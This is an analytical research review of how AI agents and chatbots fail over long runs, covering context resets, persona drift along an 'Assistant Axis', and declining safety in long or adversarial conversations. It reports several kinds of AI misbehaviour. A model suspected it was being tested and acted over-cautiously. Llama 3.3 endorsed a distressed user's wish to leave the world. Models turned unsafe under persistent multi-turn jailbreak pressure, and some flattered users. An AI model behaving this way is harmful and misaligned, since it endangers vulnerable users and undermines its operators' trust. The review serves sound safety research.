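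GPT-4o mini did best with a window of 10,000 tokens of history, worse with 30,000, and worst with 60,000. Either length or content could explain this, since a smaller window holds less text and also drops old mistakes sooner. But a sliding window removes a bad pattern only if newer messages do not repeat it. When o3-mini typed its tool calls as text, each failed call gave it another recent example to copy.

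The successor benchmark lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The strongest agents now make money over the whole year. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Claude Opus 5.

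An agent can end with a low balance without having lost coherence. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected throughout the year that it was taking a test, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Such caution lowers profits from the first day and is not a failure that builds up. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A year-end balance also cannot show how the hazard changed during the year.

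### What a reset changes

If long or cluttered contexts cause failures, developers can shorten the context. The software can drop old messages, replace them with a summary, or give parts of the task to a second agent that starts with an empty context and returns only its conclusions.

Suppose the hazard is 0.01% at the first step and rises by 0.01 percentage points at every step after that. Then 0.03% of runs survive 400 steps. If a perfect reset returns the hazard to its starting value every 20 steps, 66% survive. Each block of 20 steps then carries the same risk, so the survival curve looks memoryless over many blocks, even though the hazard still rises within each block.

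Resets are less tidy in practice. Xia and colleagues compared seven resets, and the table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp, with at most 100 turns per run.

| Method | Correct | Gave up or gave an unsure wrong answer | No answer | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 22 |
| Keep results from the last three turns | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 41 |
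| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 58 |
| Send subtasks to a second agent | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57 |

Summaries almost eliminated giving up, but many of those runs then continued to the turn limit without an answer. Part of the improvement came from searching more than twice as much. GLM-4.7 did better with summaries than with a second agent, so the best method depends on the model. Starting several separate runs and discarding those that ended in doubt also worked. This matched or beat the resets on tasks where models seldom gave up, when both used the same number of tool calls.

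A summary can also lose something the task needs. *The Horizon Gap* describes summarising as a way to fit a long task into a short context at some risk to correctness. A user might say at the start that an agent must not touch one folder. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping that instruction, it has only a 67% chance of surviving 20 summaries. Once it is gone, the agent cannot recover it from the context, and the hazard stays higher for the rest of the run, so the reset itself makes failure path-dependent. Instructions that set the assistant's persona can be lost in the same way, with the same effect.

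### A million steps with a fresh context

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an extreme form of resetting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) moves. Models that try to write out the whole solution at once usually fail beyond five or six disks.

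Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini for every move. Each call contained only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. In tests of single moves, the error rate hardly changed as they added disks, so a longer solution did not make each move harder.

A fresh context would not have been enough. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. For each move the system therefore collected several answers, until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

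1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution. With p = 0.999, that chance is about 35% for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

A fresh context stops the wording of one step from affecting the next, but voting also requires repeated answers to the same step to fail independently. Some moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs of confusion. Without this filter, the first two answers were both wrong far more often than expected by chance.

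Errors were nearly independent from step to step because the position of the disks contains everything that matters about the past. Some memory remained, since each call passed its new position to the next and a wrong position would have carried over, but the votes kept it correct. This kind of reset works when the software can store the full state in a short form, the state is right, and someone has already divided the task into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves and leave open how many important problems can be divided this way.

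Many tasks do not meet these conditions. A user's wishes may be spread over 30 messages, with no short summary that captures them all. Clearing the context also does not fix mistakes outside it, such as a bug in a program or the wrong value in Pakhomov and colleagues' grid. In the dependent repairs of *ProgramDistill*, success fell even when contexts were about the same length, so shortening the context would not remove all of the difficulty.

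## Whether a model's persona drifts, and whether the drift settles

An assistant's behaviour can also change during a conversation without any single mistake. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated user in distress who grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. At first the model replied cautiously and described its purpose as providing assistance. Later it claimed that it had never interacted with anyone like this user, and in the end it endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

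Persona drift is a gradual move away from the assistant character that developers train a model to keep. It makes failure path-dependent if a shift early in a run makes failure more likely later, even when every reply before the failure was acceptable. The effect on long runs depends on whether the drift keeps growing or settles at some level.

Early work studied characters that a developer assigns in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context. In 2024, Kenneth Li's team had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself and found significant drift within eight rounds, according to Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports the team's hypothesis that the system prompt loses influence as the rest of the context grows. Lu and colleagues asked whether models also drift from their default character when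 there is no system prompt.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

While a language model writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that shows how assistant-like a reply is. They studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and had each model answer the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A separate model checked which answers were in character, and the average activations over those answers gave a vector for the role. Each model also answered the questions as itself, which gave a vector for the default assistant.

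Lu and colleagues then searched for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, fantastical characters lay at one end of it, and roles such as reviewer and analyst lay at the other, close to the default assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as

v = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average activations of the roles)

A reply's position on the axis is how far its activations extend in this direction.

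The axis also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues added a multiple of v to the activations, the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that assigned them a harmful character. Subtracting a multiple of v made the models invent human names and life stories more often.

### Coding, writing, therapy and philosophy

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation moves a model along the axis by having Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user. For every pairing of user and model, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI.

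The models stayed in the assistant range throughout coding and writing conversations. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well towards the other end of the scale, whichever model played the user. The average at each turn covers only the conversations that lasted that long, so some of the late movement could come from shorter conversations dropping out.

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis predicts harm. They gave each model a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant end, but "demon" led to more harmful replies, so the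 character also mattered. The prompt assigned the role outright, so this result concerns role-play, and gradual drift may carry a different risk.

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models in character by limiting how far their activations could move, a method they call activation capping. If h is the list of activations at one layer and τ is the lowest position allowed, the software replaces h with

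h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length one, and h·v is the current position. With a limit of 5 and a position of 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v and the position rises to 5. A position of 7 does not change.

Capping several layers at once cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues also replayed a few conversations that had drifted, using the same user messages but with capping applied. In the one with the distressed user, the capped Llama suggested seeking contact with other people and recognised the signs of an emergency. These replays are the only direct test of capping against gradual drift.

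### The latest message or the accumulated history

A model could move along the axis in a therapy-like conversation because its own earlier replies pull it there, or because it is responding to messages that become more emotional. The drift is path-dependent only if the model's earlier replies contribute to it.

Lu and colleagues' analysis supports the second explanation. They predicted the model's position in each reply from the meaning of the user message before it, using about 15,000 messages per model. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They concluded that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position.

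However, the user's message also carries information about the earlier conversation. In one message that caused drift, the user complained that the model was "still hedging", which a user would write only after several hedged replies. The analysis also did not include the model's previous position as a predictor, so it cannot show how much that position improves the prediction once the message is known.

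A cleaner test sends the same messages after different histories. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) did this with three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In some conversations the model first presented itself as the user's only support, and in others it directed the user towards other people. Both then continued with identical neutral messages. To measure the model's stance, Chen asked a fixed question in a copy of the conversation and then discarded the copy, so that the measurement did not affect the rest of the conversation.

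The two groups stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale, even after Chen removed the system prompts that had created the difference. Deleting the turns that had caused a shift reversed it, but adding more turns barely did. The stance stopped strengthening after about six turns. This is strong evidence of path-dependence, but only for extreme stances. Human raters agreed well on extreme stances and hardly at all on the replies in between.

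Chen also found that, in short contexts, a single assertion changed the model's replies, but the effect shrank by about 80% with each further turn.

Some messages can also reverse a shift. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it began giving unethical advice. After several practical how-to questions, its position returned to the assistant range, and it refused to explain how to get a fake passport in half the attempts. The conversation history may determine the model's persona unless the latest message contains a strong cue.

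Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, estimated how strongly a model's behaviour in one turn carries over to the next. They labelled each reply by whether it contained a given behaviour, such as a refusal. They then added the probability that a reply with the behaviour is followed by another with it to the probability that a reply without it is followed by another without it. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. Across six data sets it averaged 1.31, and it was highest for refusals. On one set of unsafe requests, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply.

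Part of this carry-over probably comes from the similarity between consecutive questions. Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before, and even a model with no memory tends to treat similar questions similarly. The carry-over weakened when they shuffled the questions. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent topic, but the loss of similarity between consecutive questions would also explain it.

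Even taken at face value, a sum of 1.31 implies a short memory. In a two-state model like this one, the influence of the starting state is multiplied each turn by the sum minus 1, here 0.31. After four turns, less than 1% of that influence would remain (0.31^4).

### Personal questions in the middle of coding sessions

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations were short and stayed on topic. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 much longer sessions, in which developers had used Claude Code or Codex CLI to work on real projects. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

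Ding and colleagues saved the context at some point in a session and asked a question in a copy, leaving the original untouched. The main questions were about the model itself, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed having preferences got a 3, and one that chose Python and praised its fast feedback got a 0. They then compared each score with the score after meaningless filler of the same length. The difference, which they call the drift gap, therefore excludes any effect of length alone.

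They tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 agent steps. For 17 of them, the gap was at least 0.3 points. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning before answering predicted the size of the gap. Most of these models were reading a session that a Claude model had produced, so the test measures their response to another model's style as well as to a long session.

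Ding and colleagues also measured when the gap first appeared in four Claude models, using 25 answers for each condition.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

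The margins of error are around 0.4 points, so the later differences within each column mean little. In the three models that drifted, most of the change came within the first 25 steps. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly.

Most of these measurements gave the model a window of about 30,000 characters, which could hide a slow build-up over a whole session. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with the full text and found a change of 0.01 points from start to end. However, the 95% confidence interval, −0.17 to 0.18, was wide enough to include a change as large as the average gap for Sonnet 5, which was 0.17.

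Compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary, did not restore the persona. Over 169 compactions the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, and in the session used for all 23 models it rose about as often as it fell. Shuffled text from the same session and text from an unrelated session shifted the answers by nearly the same amount as the original. The drift here therefore seems to depend on the kind of text in the context, not on the session's details or the order of events. Two coding runs with different histories would then drift about equally, so these results offer only weak support for path-dependence.

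Lu and colleagues found that models stayed stable during coding, while Ding and colleagues found drift. The difference may come from what they measured. Lu and colleagues looked at replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues changed the subject and asked about the model, which can reveal a shift that doesn't show while the user sticks to code.

The size of the measured shift depends on the judge model. For Sonnet 5, average gaps ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, so even the direction of the shift varied. All five scored Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Among models tested in September 2026, the main judge's scores showed a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

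Naming a favourite programming language is not in itself a failure. The models' answers to questions such as "Who are you?" hardly changed. The shift caused some practical problems, because older Claude models more often added unwanted text when told to output a single command. Results were no worse with formats that specified the exact output.

### One reminder and its placebos

Ding and colleagues tried to restore the persona with a single exchange of about 78 tokens. In it, they reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it an example of a correctly formatted answer. The table gives Sonnet 5's average scores on the questions about itself, including scores after placebo exchanges of the same shape but with unrelated content.

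| Text inserted into the session | Score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: short headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The same instruction twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The reminder still worked more than 50 messages later. But the placebos had a quarter to a half of its effect, so any tidy exchange seems to help somewhat. On strict formatting tasks unrelated to the reminder's example, models complied 82% of the time with no insertion, 90% with the reminder and 89% with a placebo.

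The reminder also supplies the answer to the test, because it states that the model has no preferences and the questions then ask about preferences. A high score shows that the model follows a recent instruction, which is useful, but the earlier drift may still be present. A much smaller study, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, covered 27 conversations and detected no difference between periodic reminders and a persona instruction given once.

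Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen3-32B's activations back along the Assistant Axis, but this did not restore the persona in its answers either, even though the model's position on the axis recovered. However, they changed only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had found that capping activations has a useful effect only when it is applied to several layers at once.

### A model of drift with a restoring pull

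If drift appears early and then stays level, something must stop it from growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Drift No More?* that large deviations tend to shrink and small ones tend to grow, so drift fluctuates around an equilibrium.

One study measured how far models stray from their instructions, which is broader than persona drift. At each turn, it compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next words with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In another, they played customers with a fixed goal. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence rose and fell but did not keep growing.

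Writing D_t for the divergence at turn t, Dongre and colleagues fitted

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t + noise

When b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall at the next turn. The expected change is zero at the equilibrium D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was about 20.4. The same equation can also be written as

D_(t+1) − D* = (1 + b) × (D_t − D*) + noise

so 1 + b is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next turn. A value of 0.9 would mean a slow return to equilibrium, and a value of 0 would mean no memory at all.

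The fitted values of b were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. For the two larger models, almost none of the drift in one turn carried over to the next. Independent random fluctuations would also produce a slope of −1, because an unusually high value is followed on average by an ordinary one. The results are good evidence that drift did not grow in these conversations, but they give little support to the idea that a restoring pull was holding back an accumulating state. An eight-turn conversation also has only seven turn-to-turn changes, too few to reveal a slow build-up.

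Reminders of the original goal lowered the average divergence in the customer task by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it for the 70B model, from 14.8 to 15.7. With reminders, b for the 8B model was −2.44, so each turn would multiply a deviation from equilibrium by 1 + b, or −1.44. The deviation would change sign and grow at every turn instead of settling.

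Other experiments give mixed results on whether drift levels off. In Chen's experiment, stances stopped strengthening after about six turns. Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns, and each model ended in its own characteristic region of style and content across 20 topics. But *StateWise* (2026) reports that a model's score for following its standing instructions fell steadily over eight turns, from 0.887 to 0.653. From the fourth turn on, the score fell by about 0.03 per turn, with no clear sign of levelling off.

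A model's persona may drift and then settle into an undesirable state. Ko and Geiping recount that when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90% of conversations moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude towards an end state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

### How the hazard would rise and then flatten

Suppose that a share ρ of the drift carries over from each turn to the next, and that every turn adds the same new amount. Starting from none at turn 1, the drift at turn t is 1 − ρ^(t−1) of its final level. If the hazard is 0.2% without drift and 1% once drift has settled, and rises in proportion to drift in between, then

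λ_t = 0.2% + 0.8% × (1 − ρ^(t−1))

The table compares ρ = 0.9 with ρ = 0.04, the value implied by Dongre and colleagues' fit for GPT-4.1. The first column has no pull, and drift adds 0.08 percentage points to the hazard at every turn. The hazards are illustrative because no study has measured how much a given amount of drift raises the chance of failure.

| Turn | No pull | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
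| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.97% |
| 6 | 0.60% | 0.53% | 1.00% |
| 11 | 1.00% | 0.72% | 1.00% |
| 21 | 1.80% | 0.90% | 1.00% |
| 51 | 4.20% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Runs surviving 100 turns | 1% | 40% | 37% |

Almost no run survives 100 turns unless a pull makes the drift settle, in which case survival is close to the 37% that a constant hazard of 1% per turn would give. Drift that settles therefore changes the risk of failure early in a run, and later failures look memoryless.

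In this calculation every run drifts in the same way, so the hazard depends only on the turn number. Chen's results suggest that runs can instead settle at different levels, depending on how they began. Suppose half the runs settle at a hazard of 0.2% per turn and half at 1.8%. The average hazard among surviving runs then falls from 1% to 0.47% over 100 turns because the riskier runs tend to fail sooner, even though no individual run has become safer.

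## How far safe behaviour declines as conversations lengthen

In February 2023 Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model and that most users found their answers within five turns. A few days later the company raised the session limit to six turns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

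A session limit forces a reset, which prevents failures only if the risk per turn rises during a session. If the risk of failure is a constant 1% per turn, someone who takes 50 turns has a 39% chance of at least one failure, whether they take them in one session or in ten sessions of five turns.

OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI gave no figures. The example would also fit a small, constant chance of failure at each reply, which would eventually produce a failure, but "degrade" implies that later replies are riskier than earlier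 ones.

In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI tested them on real-world scenarios chosen for their higher likelihood of failure, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the same warning about its new tests on mental health and emotional reliance.

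OpenAI's description does not specify the number of turns, or whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, about 8% of 50-turn conversations would be free of failures. If 95% of 50-turn conversations were free of failures, the average hazard would be about 0.1% per turn.

The same update scored 91% on a separate set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Because the two tests used different conversations, the higher score on long conversations does not show that length makes the model safer. OpenAI also reported that the new model's safety "holds up better" in long conversations about self-harm, which suggests that an earlier model's safety had declined with length.

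A model can also fail by not taking into account what the user said earlier. A request that looks ordinary by itself can be dangerous if the user has already shown signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect such signs with later requests. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. Clearing the context would make this kind of failure more likely.

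In OpenAI's tests on long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates or say whether these are relative gains. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, leaving a 70% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, leaving a 10% failure rate. The results also do not show whether risk rises from turn to turn, because they compare versions of the system rather than earlier and later replies.

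The summaries can introduce errors of their own. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could affect every conversation that uses it.

### More turns or more risk in each turn

The cumulative failure rate rises with every turn even when the hazard is constant, but a fall in the average safety of individual replies means that later replies are worse. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) reports that repeated single-turn attempts to get harmful output from a model work about as well as long exchanges, which supports the view that extra turns mainly provide extra chances.

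Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, report cumulative rates for a milder failure, closer to persona drift than to dangerous advice. They wrote a code of conduct for chatbots that prohibits, among other things, flattery, claims of human experiences and attempts to prolong a conversation. They searched WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the code but a later one broke it.

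Sixteen models each wrote a reply at every turn of these conversations, with ChatGPT's original replies in the history rather than their own. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies against 728 checks, each covering one requirement in one conversation. A model failed a check if any of its replies broke the requirement. Huang and colleagues also tested most of the models on a separate set of 969 opening messages, with one reply to each.

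The table compares the two failure rates for six models. The middle column shows the rate expected from two independent replies, each with the same risk as an opening reply.

| Model | Opening reply | Two independent replies | Any reply in a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 25.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 47.0% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 49.0% | 42.6% |
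| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 63.9% | 37.5% |

Every conversation had at least two turns, and the average was 2.4. Of the 15 models tested on both sets, only Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 exceeded the two-reply figure. Opus 4.7 exceeded it by about three points, which the conversations with more than two turns could explain. A constant risk per reply can account for the results of the other 13 models.

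The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different messages and a different mix of requirements. Huang and colleagues also chose the longer conversations because ChatGPT had failed at a later turn, which favours conversations whose later messages are harder to answer well. The high rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came mainly from flattery and from imitating casual human speech, is therefore weak evidence of a rising hazard.

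In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues measured failures at each turn. They started with 90 opening messages and the replies to them from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model then played the user for three more exchanges, without being told to provoke a failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the later Gemini replies. When the first reply had broken a requirement, about 68% of the replies at each later turn broke it too. When the first reply had followed the requirement, the share that broke it rose from 25.6% at turn 2 to 31.5% at turn 4.

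That rise looks like an increasing hazard, but the later figure includes conversations that had already failed. Among those with a clean first reply, 45.9% had failed at least once by turn 4. Since 25.6% failed at turn 2, the other 20.3% must have failed for the first time at turn 3 or 4. They came from the 74.4% that were still clean after turn 2, so the average hazard h over those two turns satisfies

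0.744 × (1 − h)² = 0.541

which gives h ≈ 0.15. The hazard of a first failure therefore fell from about 26% to 15% per turn, even as the share of bad replies rose. Both can happen if failures tend to repeat and the most vulnerable conversations fail early.

### Persistent users over 51 replies

The steepest declines come from much longer conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models against a simulated user who kept pursuing the same harmful goal. The goal concerned either weapons or medical advice that should come from a professional. A second copy of the model under test played the user, so neither side was more capable. The classifier model Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

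Salmani and Lewis ran two experiments. In the first, they generated two alternatives for every message on both sides, which produced 2,048 possible conversations of six replies from each starting point. They repeated this ten times for each model and goal. In the second, they followed 2,500 separate conversations per model and goal for 51 replies. The table shows the share of replies judged safe at three points.

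| Model and goal | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Having more chances to fail in a longer conversation cannot explain this decline, because each figure covers replies at a single point in the conversation. The starting rates are less certain than the later ones. In the first experiment, each starting rate comes from only 20 replies, so a rate of 100% is compatible with a true failure risk of up to about 14%, but the decline is much larger than that.

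The hazard of a first unsafe reply could still have been constant. Suppose an unsafe reply follows a safe one 18% of the time, and a safe reply follows an unsafe one 5% of the time. If every conversation starts with a safe reply, the share of safe replies at reply t is

0.22 + 0.78 × 0.77^(t−1)

In this example, the 6th reply is safe in 43% of conversations and the 51st in 22%, the same as Llama 3.2's results on the medical goal. If all earlier replies were safe, the chance that the next one is unsafe is 18% at every turn. Failure is path-dependent here only because one unsafe reply makes the next more likely.

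This calculation does not fully match the results, because it levels off after about 15 replies, while Salmani and Lewis describe a further decline near the end. But it shows why the hazard cannot be worked out from the share of safe replies alone. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests also measure the time to the first unsafe reply and how often models recover after partly complying.

The decline does not seem to come from users' messages becoming more dangerous. Llama Guard also labelled the user's messages, and the share labelled safe generally rose while the assistant's replies became less safe. After about 15 to 20 exchanges, around half or more of the user's messages were labelled safe for much of the remaining conversation. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the earlier conversation affects the model's replies.

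However, a user can pursue a harmful goal with a message that looks harmless. A user who has already received an unsafe answer may also need only a mild follow-up, so the model's failure could be the reason the messages become safer. And Llama Guard may be more likely to flag the same reply as unsafe when it follows a long harmful conversation. Salmani and Lewis did not vary the history while keeping the latest message fixed, so they could not separate the effects of repetition, length and the model's earlier replies.

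The experiment covered only two harmful goals and three fairly small models. It shows that a large decline can happen, but not how common it is or whether the strongest current models would decline as much over 51 replies.

### Conversations that get harder by design

A safety score that falls with each turn is evidence of rising risk only if the user's messages stay about equally difficult. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the sharpest falls, but its user messages were designed to become more harmful. It tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, based on 67 ethical guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini each scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the two scores were averaged. The median fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

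They measured each fall with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was 0.75 between the first and second turns and 0.24 between the second and third. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random second-turn reply would score below a random first-turn reply about 70% of the time, and a random third-turn reply would score below a random second-turn reply about 57% of the time.

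Every model received the same user messages, whatever it replied. In the example Liu and colleagues print, the first message is a harmless academic question and the last is an explicitly harmful request. A model that saw only the latest message would probably also score lower on the last one. To measure the effect of the conversation, researchers would need to send the final message by itself and compare the scores. Without that comparison, the fall from 9.5 to 5.5 does not show that the hazard rises with length.

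The differences between models are more informative, because every model received the same messages. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 on all three turns, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini stayed between 8 and 9. Three models specialised for medicine fell below 4 by the third turn. One of them, II-Medical-8B, averaged 4.50 across the conversation, compared with 5.60 for Qwen3-8B, the general model it was built from. The larger II-Medical-32B-Preview averaged 4.85, compared with 6.40 for Qwen3-32B. Further training on medical material seems to have made these models less safe, so a decline over three turns depends on the model's training as well as on the conversation.

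The automated scores were reasonably close to human scores, and were within two points of them for 76.5% of the 327 replies sampled.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

Safety can also decline when replies withhold help. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) simulated conversations between 12 models and a child aged 7 to 11. Gemma 4 31B played the child for five turns in each of 100 scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored every reply from 1 to 5 on content safety, suitability for the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries.

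For each model and topic, Arif and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average scores across the five turns. The table gives the points lost per turn when the model had been told the child's age. A negative number means the replies improved. The second column averages the results for all 12 models.

| Topic | 12 models | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
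| Sexual content and boundaries | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 0.16 | 0.52 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Physical health | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Online safety | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Family and relationships | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Hate and bias | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Aggression and bullying | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Moral questions | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
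| School conduct | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Harmless questions | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Llama 3.3 70B got much worse in conversations about self-harm, losing 0.52 points per turn, or about two points between the first reply and the fifth. GPT-5 Mini did not change in those conversations. Several stronger models were stable on most topics but declined on sexual content and boundaries. Qwen 3.6 27B, for instance, lost 0.24 points per turn on that topic and almost nothing elsewhere.

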